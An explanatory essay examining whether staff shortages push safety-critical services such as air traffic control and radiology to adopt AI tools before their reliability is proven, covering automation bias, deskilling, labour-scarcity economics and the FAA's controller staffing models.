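# Understaffing and the Adoption of AI in Safety-Critical Work

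## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Safety-critical work is work in which an error can directly cause death or serious injury, such as keeping aircraft apart, reading scans for cancer, or deciding which emergency call gets the next ambulance. These services are often short of qualified people, and software companies and governments offer artificial intelligence (AI) as part of the remedy. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, is thousands of certified controllers below full staffing and that many of its controllers work mandatory overtime. Understaffing makes AI tools attractive, but it may also take away the time and practice people need to notice when a tool is wrong.

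That worry is a chain of four links:

1. Staff are short.
2. The institution adopts a tool to relieve them.
3. It does so before anyone has established how reliable the tool is.
4. The remaining operators (the people who use the tool's output and answer for the result) cannot check it.

The account is right only if all four links hold, and any one can fail while the others hold. A hospital may have plenty of radiologists and buy the software anyway. A hospital that is short of them may pay for overtime or let the waiting list grow, and buy nothing. A tool may already have years of trial data when it is adopted. It may also take over so much routine work that operators have more time for checking than before, as its sponsors promise. Someone who gave each link seven chances in ten, and treated the links as independent, would give the whole account about one chance in four. If the account is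 right, the links are not independent, because the same shortage produces both the hurry and the missing checks, but that dependence also needs evidence.

Two of the links also imply a comparison with full staffing. If an institution adopted a tool *to relieve* its staff, then with a full roster it would not have adopted the tool, or not so soon. Blaming shortage for poor checking likewise implies that a full, rested crew would have checked better. People also defer to software in comfortable conditions, so evidence that they defer does not support the account unless it shows that they defer more when colleagues are missing.

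### Shortage, substitution and checking

A workplace is understaffed when it has fewer qualified people than it needs to do the work to the standard the institution has set. The size of the shortage depends on the staffing model. If planners raise the number of aircraft they expect one controller to handle, or the amount of overtime they regard as normal, the same roster can go from short to full.

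A decision aid is a tool that recommends or warns while a person keeps the decision. Substitution means letting a tool do some or all of the work that a qualified person did before. A decision aid partly substitutes for an operator if she stops doing the analysis that used to precede her decision, even though she still formally signs off on it. Whether this has happened depends on checking, which means judging the tool's output against evidence the operator has examined independently.

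Suppose a tool suggests that an air traffic controller send a flight south of a line of storms. She checks the suggestion if she looks at the weather herself, counts the aircraft already in the southern sector, perhaps asks the colleague working that sector whether he can take one more, and decides where she would send the flight before comparing her answer with the tool's. She approves it if she reads it, finds nothing odd and presses accept. The keystroke and the log entry are the same in both cases, and if the advice is good, the flight arrives safely either way. But if the storm has moved and the tool's weather feed is ten minutes old, she is more likely to catch the error by checking.

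(Real tools of this sort, such as the FAA's SMART, mostly serve traffic flow management, the planning of routes and departure times so that demand fits capacity. Separation, which keeps individual aircraft safely apart, is a different job.)

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, makes the same distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and advises institutions to treat a system as though it ran on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS is concerned with decisions about individual rights, such as welfare claims and custody, but nothing in its reasoning is specific to them.

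An acceptance rate of 98 per cent could mean that the tool is excellent or that the operator is inattentive, and the log does not show which. Only cases in which the advice is wrong can reveal the difference, and with a good tool these are rare unless someone inserts them deliberately.

### Why an operator may be unable to check

The simplest reason is lack of time. Review capacity is the number of outputs that the available staff can check in a given period. A controller who needs four minutes to check an output properly can check fifteen an hour. If the tool produces thirty an hour, half are accepted without a proper check, however good she is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that human review under this kind of pressure degrades into rubber-stamping, and lists workload management among the known remedies. A more accurate tool does not necessarily help. *Flow-by-Flow*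 (2026) calculates that if AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The remaining errors are also rarer, and human inspectors are disproportionately bad at spotting rare things.

Even with unlimited time, an operator may have no independent information. A controller whose only picture of the weather is the tool's summary has nothing to check the tool's suggestion against. Omissions are even harder to catch. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology scenarios in text, each containing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When he asked four language models for all significant findings, they reported the second one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in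 between 8 and 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A doctor who saw only the nodule report would have no sign that anything was missing. The study is a single-author preprint that used written cases and had other language models as judges, and it did not test whether doctors would recover the missing finding from the scan. In a smaller probe, a separate model with an open-ended brief restored every omitted finding, which suggests that the second source should not be restricted to the same narrow task as the first.

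An operator may also have enough time and information but lack the practised skill to use them. This part of the worry goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's short paper about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge noted that skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and they then need to be more skilled and less loaded than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

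She also argues that when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If management installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why that judgement should be trusted here. She calls the operator's job of monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". She cites an experiment by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer aiding, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A tool meant to relieve operators may therefore take up more of their time if they really check it.

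The remedy depends on which of these reasons applies. More staff would relieve a lack of time but do little for an operator who cannot see the underlying data. Training restores skill, but it takes people off the roster for days or weeks, which is hardest for a short-staffed service. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats the conditions separately, calling for a maximum workload per shift, outputs that users can interpret, and periodic tests of operators without the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists available time and resources alongside the overseer's knowledge and the design of the technology. It warns that poor arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Understaffing reduces time directly and skill more slowly.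 It has little to do with missing information, so advice that goes unchecked for that reason does not count as evidence for the shortage account.

### Automation bias, complacency and deskilling

Three terms from automation research recur in this subject. Automation bias means following a tool's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking", meaning a shortcut that people use instead of looking carefully. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided after a tool has taken it over.

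The evidence on complacency is the most suggestive for the shortage account. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift. Handling several tasks late in a long shift fairly describes understaffed work. But the 2010 review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so full staffing would presumably reduce the problem without removing it.

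Deskilling happens over months or years, and a good tool may make it worse. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates an organisation that chooses how much unaided practice to pay for. With the most informative automated checker, the organisation stops paying for practice, so it catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works but 21.5 per cent at the start of an outage. With the least informative checker, it catches 86.8 per cent and 75.0 per cent. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the pattern is consistent with what Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

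### Other reasons to adopt a tool

An understaffed institution may buy AI for reasons other than the shortage. Later evidence has to distinguish shortage from at least four other explanations.

If cost cutting drives adoption, AI should appear wherever the savings are large, including in fully staffed workplaces, and posts should disappear afterwards. If ageing equipment drives it, new software should arrive when old systems are due for replacement. This is a plausible explanation at the FAA, whose administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that its facilities are "grossly archaic, obsolete", as FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported. If vendor and political enthusiasm drives it, adoption should follow funding and announcements more closely than local need. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told WWNO that "when you call it AI, it gets a lot of attention".

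The remaining rival explanation is that institutions adopt the tool because it makes the work safer, in which case a fully staffed institution should want it too. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed medicines in a simulated system. In the simplest scenarios, correct alerts reduced the number of prescribing errors the students missed by 38.3 per cent compared with no alerts, while incorrect decision support increased it by 33.3 per cent. The safety gain is therefore real, but its size depends on how often the tool is right.

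Several of these motives can apply to the same tool. The case for SMART includes less stress for controllers and fewer delays. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* also lists lower fuel and overtime costs for airlines. FedScoop notes that better safety is not among the tool's aims.

### The case for adopting anyway

The most serious argument against the worry is consistent with most of it. The real alternative to an imperfect tool may be an exhausted operator or no operator, and in that case the tool shouldn't be judged against a rested specialist who checks everything. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues similarly that trained people tire and lapse, that an imperfect AI layer can still interrupt a chain of errors, and that the layer should be judged by how much safer it makes the whole system.

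Suppose that, ignoring false alarms, a rested radiologist misses 5 dangerous findings in 100, an exhausted one misses 20, and an AI tool misses 10. If the exhausted radiologist reads every scan herself and also consults the tool, and her misses are unrelated to the tool's, both will miss only 2 in 100. If she merely approves the tool's output, 10 will be missed, which is twice as many as the rested radiologist would miss but half as many as she would miss alone. If nobody would otherwise read the scans, the tool is far better than nothing, because without it all 100 findings would be missed.

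So adoption can be the right choice even if nobody checks the tool's output. But the argument depends on knowing the tool's miss rate. If the tool misses 30 in 100, approving its output is worse than letting the tired radiologist work alone, and an institution that skipped the testing cannot tell whether this is the case. The disagreement between the two sides therefore depends more on whether the tool was proven before it was used than on whether operators check its output.

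### What each kind of evidence can settle

Staffing records can establish whether a workplace is understaffed, and by whose standard, but not why anyone bought software. Labour-market statistics can show whether labour shortages tend to lead to automation across many firms or regions, though a tendency among factories is weak evidence about the motives of one aviation agency. For a particular tool, contracts, test reports and launch dates can establish the order of events, and therefore whether anyone had measured its reliability before people relied on it. Operators and officials can describe motives and what happens on shift, though people tend to describe their own decisions favourably.

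Quantitative models of checking calculate the consequences of a given time per check and number of tool outputs, so their results are only as reliable as those inputs. Experiments can vary the workload while keeping the tool the same, which makes them the best evidence on whether workload itself causes deference to the tool, but their subjects are often students or volunteers using a simulator. An accident investigation can establish in great detail that an understaffed crew and a warning system failed together on one occasion, but not how often this happens, because nobody investigates uneventful shifts.

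Clinical trials measure whether patients do better or worse with an AI tool under the trial's staffing conditions. Results from ordinary deployment reflect real staffing, but other things usually changed in the same months. Rules on testing and minimum staffing show what regulators require before a tool replaces a person, but checking whether institutions comply requires an audit.

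## Economic theory and statistics on labour shortage and automation

Economists have argued for almost a century that employers automate because workers are scarce. John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", particularly to inventions that save on whichever input has become expensive. According to this theory, called induced innovation, wages rise when workers are hard to find, so a machine that saves an hour of work is worth more and firms look for such machines.

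H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because labour was scarcer in America. Robert Allen later argued that new cotton-spinning machines spread quickly in Britain and slowly in France and India because British wages were higher, so the machines saved more money there. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2010) cites both but points out that scarce labour can also discourage new technology, because fewer people are available to use a new machine and firms have less profit to spend on it. In the most widely used models of economic growth, labour scarcity slows technological progress.

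### When scarcity encourages technology

According to Acemoglu, whether labour scarcity encourages a technology depends on how the technology affects the marginal product of labour, meaning the extra output from one more worker. Scarcity encourages technology that lowers this marginal product as it improves, which he calls strongly labour saving, and discourages technology that raises it, which he calls strongly labour complementary.

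A labour shortage encourages suppliers to improve a technology if better technology makes an extra worker less valuable. The effect is symmetric, so an extra worker also makes better technology less valuable. If a supplier has improved the technology until the next improvement would no longer pay for itself, a loss of workers makes that improvement profitable. If technology and workers make each other more valuable, a shortage discourages improvement.

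Acemoglu gives a numerical example of the labour-saving case. Let L be the amount of labour and θ the extent to which machines have taken over tasks from people. With the amounts of capital and land fixed at 1, the supplier chooses θ to maximise

3[θ + (1 − θ)L^(1/3)] − 3θ²/2

where the last term is the cost of developing the technology. The best choice is θ = 1 − L^(1/3). When L is 1/64, θ is 0.75 and the wage is 4. A minimum wage of 5 then cuts employment to 1/125, which has the same effect as making labour scarcer, and θ rises to 0.80.

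In the complementary case, the development cost is the same but the technology multiplies what workers produce, so the supplier maximises 3θL^(1/3) − 3θ²/2. The best choice is now θ = L^(1/3), and the same loss of workers reduces θ from 0.25 to 0.20. This is a simple version of the standard Cobb-Douglas production function, and Acemoglu shows that labour scarcity always discourages technology with this function.

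In a service with a fixed amount of work, a mild staff shortage can make a tool more valuable, but a severe shortage reduces that benefit because fewer people are left to use it. Suppose a control centre has to handle 100 flights an hour, each controller can handle 10, and a tool raises that to 12. With ten controllers, the tool adds nothing. With nine, it lets the centre handle all 100 flights instead of 90. With four, the centre handles 48 instead of 40.

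There is no general reason to expect the most understaffed workplaces to automate most. However, Acemoglu finds that technology tends to be labour-saving in models where machines take over people's tasks, which makes replacing workers with machines the more likely response to a shortage.

### Factories and farms

The broadest evidence concerns industrial robots. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compared robot adoption in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. It measured ageing as the expected change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. Younger and middle-aged people do most manual production work, so a country that is ageing quickly runs short of workers for it. Ageing alone accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation between countries in robot adoption. The number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from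 0.87 to 5.05 in the faster-ageing half of the countries and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the slower-ageing half.

Countries that age quickly may differ from others in ways that also favour robots. To partly address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which later migration could not have affected, and found a very similar pattern. The response was also stronger in industries that rely more on middle-aged workers and in those where robots can do more of the work. But ageing had no such effect on computers or manual machine tools, which tend to help workers rather than replace them. An AI tool could do either, so the result does not necessarily apply to AI.

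Ageing is also slow and predictable, so manufacturers can see the shortage coming. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that current and future ageing predicted robot adoption, while past ageing did not. A hospital department that loses a third of its staff in a year faces a more sudden shortage.

On 31 December 1964 the United States ended the bracero agreements, under which almost half a million Mexican workers a year had come to do seasonal farm work. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compares states by how heavily they relied on these workers in 1955. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros made up more than a fifth of hired seasonal labour. The paper's model implies that wages in a typical high-reliance state would have risen by about 12 per cent if farmers had not changed how they produced. The paper finds no sign that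 wages or the employment of domestic workers rose faster in the states that lost the most braceros.

Machinery seems to be part of the explanation. Tomato harvesters had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest, but few growers used them. California's growers adopted them rapidly once the braceros were gone, while growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, did not. Production fell sharply and lastingly in five of the six crops without a comparable machine that Clemens and colleagues tracked. The authors describe their evidence on mechanisation as suggestive, but the contrast between California and Ohio is hard to explain without the shortage.

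### Nursing homes in Japan

Elderly care is closer to safety-critical work, and Japan has both a severe shortage of care workers and many robots. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) examines 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017. About 26 per cent used at least one robot, most often a monitor that detects when a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help. Homes that buy robots may differ from those that don't, so the study relied on differences in government subsidies between prefectures. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many more robots per home than others, for reasons that did not appear to reflect local staffing.

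On this estimate, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28 per cent and the number of nurses by 39 per cent. All of the increase was among non-regular staff, who have flexible contracts and often work part-time. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12. The survey did not record hours, so the homes may have employed more people without providing more hours of care. Managers of homes with robots were less likely to see retention as a problem. Turnover among care workers also appeared to fall, but the change was not statistically significant.

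*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a later study by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, used surveys from 2020 and 2022. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, homes that adopted more robots lost fewer staff, used restraints less and had fewer bed sores. Robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. These are all associations, and the better results may reflect well-run homes buying more robots. The falls are the only hint in these studies that a machine might have harmed the people it was meant to serve.

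For the shortage account, the main difficulty is that these estimates run from robots to staffing. The account needs evidence in the other direction, and there the nursing homes give a mixed answer. The homes most likely to have robots were larger, owned more lifting and weighing equipment, employed a human resources manager, and were trying to improve pay to keep their staff. That sounds more like a well-organised home than a desperate one. On the other hand, a simple comparison shows only 3 to 8 per cent more staff in homes with robots, much less than the subsidy-based estimate. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes struggling to hire may also have been more likely to buy robots, which would pull the simple comparison down. That is a plausible guess, but they did not test it directly. What they did establish is that adoption followed subsidies, which fits the rival explanation that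 political enthusiasm and funding drive it. (The government did introduce the subsidies partly because care workers were scarce, so a national shortage may still lie behind them.)

Evidence about AI itself is weaker. Schiffer, Rothermel and colleagues (2025), in *Look*, describe twelve AI projects in German industry, including one to capture the knowledge of workers who operate machines that make yarn for medical implants. The researchers cite a shortage of skilled workers as a reason to automate, and mention firms that cut production because workers refused night shifts. But they mention that publicity about AI puts pressure on companies too, and they did not measure whether firms with more vacancies adopted more AI.

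### Why safety-critical services differ

A public service that does safety-critical work has fewer ways to respond to a labour shortage than a tomato grower, who can raise wages, buy a harvester or plant a different crop.

Public employers usually set pay by grade and collective agreement, so a shortage may not produce the wage rise that Hicks's argument depends on. It may show up instead as overtime, delays and vacant posts. Because a vacant post saves a salary, a manager who looks only at the payroll may see no reason to automate, though one who has to answer for the delays may be eager to.

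The shortage lasts because new staff take a long time to train. Japanese nursing homes with robots took on more part-time staff, but a control centre cannot do the same with controllers, who need years of training before they can work alone. Higher pay might attract more trainees without putting many more qualified people on shift this year, so a tool available within months is attractive. The decision to adopt it is also hard to reverse. If the institution trains fewer people because it expects the tool to work, and the tool performs worse than expected, it will take years to train the staff it needs.

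Safety-critical services also find it hard to turn work away. Farmers who had no machine grew less, but an emergency line cannot stop answering calls. Some services can delay part of their work, as hospitals do when they let waiting lists grow and air traffic managers do when they delay flights. The less a service can refuse or delay work, the more a shortage pushes it towards whatever tool is available.

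Finally, errors in safety-critical work largely harm people other than the employer who adopts the tool. Harvesters were unsuited to delicate tomatoes for the fresh market, and a grower who used one anyway would have had fewer tomatoes to sell. When a tool misses a tumour, the patient bears most of the harm. Lawsuits, insurance premiums and damage to its reputation shift some of the loss to the hospital, but probably not all of it.

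### A simple adoption rule

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a firm uses an available machine whenever the machine does a task more cheaply than a worker. Their rule has no term for harm to outsiders. Adding one gives:

**Adopt if the value of the labour saved exceeds the cost of the tool plus the expected harm borne by the adopter.**

The expected harm is the number of errors beyond those the available staff would have made, multiplied by the harm per error and by the share of that harm the institution pays for.

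In this example with invented figures, a hospital is considering a tool that reads scans. Over 10,000 scans, the tool costs $20,000 and saves radiologists 1,000 hours. An hour is worth $80 when the department is fully staffed. When it is short-staffed, an hour is worth $160 because the hospital would otherwise have to pay overtime or cancel a clinic. Each extra missed finding does $200,000 of harm, and the hospital pays a tenth of that.

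| Per 10,000 scans | Fully staffed | Short-staffed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the hours saved | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Left after paying for the tool | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| Most extra errors the hospital will accept, paying $20,000 for each | 3 | 7 |
| Most extra errors it would accept if it paid the full $200,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The shortage more than doubles the number of extra errors the hospital will accept. This would be true even if the hospital paid for all the harm, and it isn't necessarily a mistake, since patients also suffer when nobody has time to read their scans. The mistake comes from the hospital paying for only a small share of the harm. A short-staffed hospital that pays for a tenth of it will adopt a tool that saves $140,000, even though the tool's five extra errors do $1 million of harm.

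Staff fatigue further lowers the standard a tool must meet. Suppose rested radiologists miss 6 findings in 10,000 scans and exhausted ones miss 9. The fully staffed hospital will then accept a tool that misses up to 9, while the short-staffed hospital will accept one that misses up to 16.

A shortage would not have this effect in several situations. A regulator may require higher reliability than the hospital would choose for itself. The person who holds the budget may count only salaries, so an hour is worth no more than before. Or the potential harm may be so large that the shortage makes no practical difference. If an institution expected to pay $500 million for each error, as it might after a mid-air collision, the same savings would raise the acceptable rate from 1.2 to 2.8 extra errors per 100 million cases, a difference too small for any ordinary trial to detect.

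The most important exception arises when checking the tool's output takes most of the time the tool saves. Suppose radiologists need 900 of the 1,000 saved hours to check the output properly. The remaining 100 hours are worth $8,000 at full staffing and $16,000 in a shortage, so the hospital should not buy the $20,000 tool in either case. But if the radiologists stop checking, they regain 900 hours, worth $72,000 at full staffing and $144,000 in a shortage. A shortage may therefore increase the incentive to skip checking more than it increases the incentive to buy a tool that people properly check.

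The rule also implies that, in a shortage, testing a tool before using it costs the hospital more and can prevent only a smaller loss. Suppose a trial would delay the tool's use by 10,000 scans, and the hospital fears that the tool might make 12 extra errors in those scans. If the tool turns out to be sound, the delay will have cost $60,000 at full staffing and $140,000 in a shortage. If the tool does make the 12 extra errors, using it untested would leave the hospital $180,000 worse off at full staffing and $100,000 worse off in a shortage.

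This arithmetic gives a reason to expect short-staffed institutions to adopt tools before anyone has proved that they work, but the studies of robots and harvesters cannot confirm it. They measured whether automation follows labour scarcity and did not record what employers knew about a machine's error rate when they bought it. California's growers turned to harvesters that had been available for several years, so those machines may have been proved before the growers adopted them, but Clemens and colleagues did not examine this.

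## Official records of the US controller shortage

The account begins with a staff shortage, which looks easy to establish for American air traffic control. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026–2028*, published in May 2026, the FAA sets a target of 12,563 controllers and reports that in April it had about 11,000 certified professional controllers, who are fully qualified on every position in their assigned area. Compulsory overtime has been filling the gap. Overtime cost $110 million in 2021 and $259 million in 2025, while the overtime rate rose from 3.7 to 7.3 per cent. The FAA writes that recent levels "far exceed any reasonable use of mandatory overtime".

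The size of the shortage is harder to determine because it depends on which staffing target is used and who counts as a controller. A year earlier, the FAA's published target was 14,633. The table compares both targets with the FAA's staff on 20 September 2025.

| Who counts | Number | Against 12,563 | Against 14,633 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified controllers only | 10,694 | 1,869 short | 3,939 short |
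| Plus previously certified controllers retraining at a new facility | 11,695 | 868 short | 2,938 short |
| Plus trainees at facilities | 14,224 | 1,661 over | 409 short |

The bottom row has some justification, because trainees work alone on the positions they have mastered. But they cannot cover the other positions, and using them too often delays their training. The FAA plans to adopt a measure that counts each trainee as a fraction of a controller.

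### Causes and the training pipeline

In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers for striking, and the FAA hired many replacements over the next few years. These replacements reached retirement age close together, and retirements peaked in 2007. According to the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025–2028* (2025), only three controllers hired before 1984 were still working in September 2024, so the dismissals explain little of today's shortage.

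Later gaps in hiring explain more of the shortage. Automatic budget cuts forced a hiring freeze in 2013, and the FAA hired 1,362 fewer controllers than planned between 2013 and 2015. A 35-day government shutdown in 2019 and then the pandemic disrupted hiring and training again. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (National Academies, 2025), a review Congress ordered from a Transportation Research Board committee, found that the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers its own model called for between 2013 and 2023. The committee mostly blamed outside constraints, but noted that the FAA showed no intention of reversing its staffing losses until its 2023–2024 plans.

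The FAA allows two to three years to train a new controller. Counting from the provisional job offer, the committee put the average time to qualify at 4.8 years or more for the centres that handle aircraft between airports, and 5.5 years for the largest terminal facilities, which handle aircraft at and around airports. The terminal figure is higher because most controllers there first qualify at a smaller facility. Many trainees never finish. In fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, the FAA planned to hire 2,200 people and expected to lose 743 trainees at its academy and another 208 at facilities. Training also takes up the time of working controllers, who are already scarce. Retired controllers can teach in classrooms and simulators, but National Academies notes that they cannot supervise trainees handling live traffic.

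The FAA forecasts that even if it meets every hiring goal, it will have only 11,312 certified controllers at the end of fiscal 2028, which is 1,251 below the current target. Counting controllers who are retraining after a transfer would narrow the gap to about 190. Yet when it announced the plan, the FAA (2026) promised that it "will erase the longstanding staffing shortage". To erase the shortage by 2028, the FAA would have to get more work out of each controller.

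### How the FAA calculates its target

The FAA's own staffing model starts with traffic. It estimates how many positions a facility must open in each 15-minute period of the year, then fits them into eight-hour shifts with breaks and no more than two hours on position at a stretch. This gives the number of controllers the facility needs each day. The FAA takes the figure for a busy day, one with more traffic than about nine days in ten, and multiplies it by an availability factor to allow for days off, leave, training and meetings:

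**Availability factor = (paid hours per year ÷ hours available for traffic) × 7/5**

In 2024 the model assumed that a controller was available for 1,602 of 2,087 paid hours. Dividing paid hours by available hours, then multiplying by 7/5 to account for the five-day week, gives a factor of 1.82. A facility that needs 100 controllers on a busy day must therefore employ 182.

The FAA calculates two other staffing numbers for each facility and uses the largest of the three. One is a minimum crew, which matters mainly at small facilities. The other is the number of controllers needed to keep average time on position at or below five hours per shift.

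The old target of 14,633 came from a different model, which the FAA developed with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). Managers and union representatives at each facility state which positions they need to staff on a typical busy day, and analysts check their answers against past records. The analysts then divide the total hours by eight, add 30 per cent for breaks, and multiply by an availability factor of 2.14, which assumes that each controller is available to handle traffic for 1,367 hours a year.

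The FAA's new plan describes its availability factor of 1.87 as a reduction from 2.14, but the two figures come from different models. Compared with the FAA's own earlier model, which used 1.82, the new factor slightly increases the allowance for leave, training and other duties, by about 40 hours per controller per year. For the same hours of work, going from 2.14 to 1.87 would cut the target by 12.6 per cent, to about 12,790, which accounts for most of the fall to 12,563. However, the National Academies reports that the FAA's own model had already produced a target of 12,242 for 2024. Raising that model's factor from 1.82 to 1.87 would give about 12,580, almost exactly the new target. The match is only approximate because the five-hour calculation doesn't use the factor.

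The targets for individual facilities also suggest that the model changed. Kalamazoo's target fell from 60 to 39, the Albuquerque centre's stayed at 234, and Nashville's rose from 41 to 52, whereas a lower factor alone would have cut them all by about an eighth. The New York centre lost five certified controllers in a year but went from 62 to 69 per cent of its target, because the target fell from 321 to 281.

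### The dispute over controllers' other duties

The two models give similar figures for how many controllers a busy day requires. Dividing each 2024 target by its factor gives 6,838 for the joint model and roughly 6,727 for the FAA's. They differ mainly in how much time they allow controllers away from traffic. Almost 90 per cent of the difference in hours comes from "other duties", such as taking training, teaching trainees and attending team meetings. The joint model allows 336 hours a year for these. The FAA's model allows 128, which is the 200 hours found in timekeeping records minus 72 that controllers were assumed to be able to fit into quiet periods.

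If the FAA's allowance for training is too small, even a facility that meets its staffing target will have to skip some training. Controllers would then lose some of the skill they need to check an automated tool's output. Facility managers and union representatives told the committee that some facilities had already skipped or rushed training, though the committee could not establish how widespread this was.

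NATCA wants the joint staffing model restored. In *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (NATCA, 2025), it called the FAA's approach "the root cause of the staffing crisis we now face". It put the shortage at about 3,800 controllers and said more than 41 per cent of certified controllers were working ten-hour days, six days a week. NATCA also says the FAA's timekeeping data are flawed.

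The committee agreed that some time spent on other duties is recorded by default as available time, and that records can't show how long a skipped training session would have taken. Past understaffing can therefore lead a model that relies on these records to produce a lower staffing target. But the committee thought that the joint model probably overestimates the time needed for other duties, and that it was wrong to assume none of them could be done in quiet periods. It could not validate either model, and recommended keeping the FAA's and adjusting it with a structured survey of facilities.

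The committee found that the FAA hired far fewer people than its model called for, so the model can hardly be the "root cause" of the shortage. The model's target may still be too low, and the right number may well lie between the two models' targets. WUSF's *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?* (2026) reports that Michael McCormick, an academic who helped develop the joint model, told PolitiFact that the FAA needs to hire more than 2,000 controllers a year for at least three years, whichever model it uses.

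### Is the problem allocation?

Staffing varies widely between facilities, which the national totals don't show. The National Academies committee found that about 30 per cent of facilities were more than 10 per cent below the targets from the FAA's model, and about 30 per cent were more than 10 per cent above them. Nineteen of the largest facilities had fallen 15 per cent below their targets. These nineteen handled 27 per cent of commercial operations and accounted for 40 per cent of all delays. In September 2025, Nashville had 27 certified controllers against a new target of 52, while Kalamazoo had 46 against a new target of 39.

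The committee concluded that the shortage is partly due to how controllers are distributed among facilities. A controller who transfers typically needs about 18 months to qualify at the new facility, much less than a new hire needs. But transfers are voluntary, and few relieve understaffed facilities. Since 2016, an average of 218 controllers a year had left facilities that were at least 10 per cent over their staffing targets, and only 45 of them had gone to facilities more than 10 per cent under.

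Reallocating controllers could not eliminate the shortage, however. None of the centres that handle aircraft between airports was more than 10 per cent over target, so they had no surplus to share. According to the FAA, these centres were 544 controllers short in September 2025 and terminal facilities were 325 short, even counting controllers retraining at a new facility. Nationally, the FAA was about 7 per cent short.

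Nashville has about half the certified controllers it needs. Overwork depends on the facility and the shift, so the national shortage is poor evidence about whether a particular controller has time to check a tool's output.

### Five hours on position

The FAA's main proposal for getting more from its existing staff is to have them spend more of each shift controlling traffic. Average time on position fell from 4.68 hours per eight-hour shift in 2008 to 4.01 hours in 2025. The FAA says that modern scheduling tools could raise it above five hours, and that this would be enough to meet its staffing targets. The calculation is simple:

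10,694 × 5 ÷ 4.01 ≈ 13,300

If the certified controllers employed in September 2025 spent five hours per shift on position, they would provide as much time on position as about 13,300 controllers do at the current rate, more than the 12,563 the FAA needs. An average of 4.7 hours would meet that need, and controllers came close to that average in 2008.

Many of the targets already assume that each controller works five hours. In the 2024 plan, the five-hour calculation set the target at 78 per cent of the most demanding facilities. If the new model retains that calculation, the FAA cannot count the move from four hours to five as extra staff at those facilities, because they need their full target number of controllers working five hours each.

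The FAA also assumes that controllers have time for the extra hour. For 2025 it reports an average of 1.20 hours per shift on other duties and 2.30 hours of available time, plus an hour for lunch and breaks. With time on position, these add up to 8.51 hours in an eight-hour shift, so some time is probably counted twice. If the figures for breaks and other duties are correct, about 1.8 hours remain. Raising time on position to five hours would leave about 48 minutes, and some of that may be training or meetings that controllers recorded under the wrong heading. Free time also helps only if it falls when traffic is heavy, and a controller who is free at two in the afternoon may have gone home by the evening peak.

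Spending more of each shift on position could reduce or increase controllers' fatigue. A controller who works five shifts a week at five hours each spends 25 hours on position, compared with about 24 hours for six shifts at the current average. Better scheduling might therefore give controllers back a day off without reducing the traffic they handle, but each shift would have less slack for recovering from intense work. The FAA says that scheduling tools should include measures against fatigue, but doesn't estimate how the longer time on position would affect it. The National Academies committee could not separate the effects of understaffing from those of shift patterns that disrupt sleep, because nobody had done the research that an earlier committee recommended in 2014.

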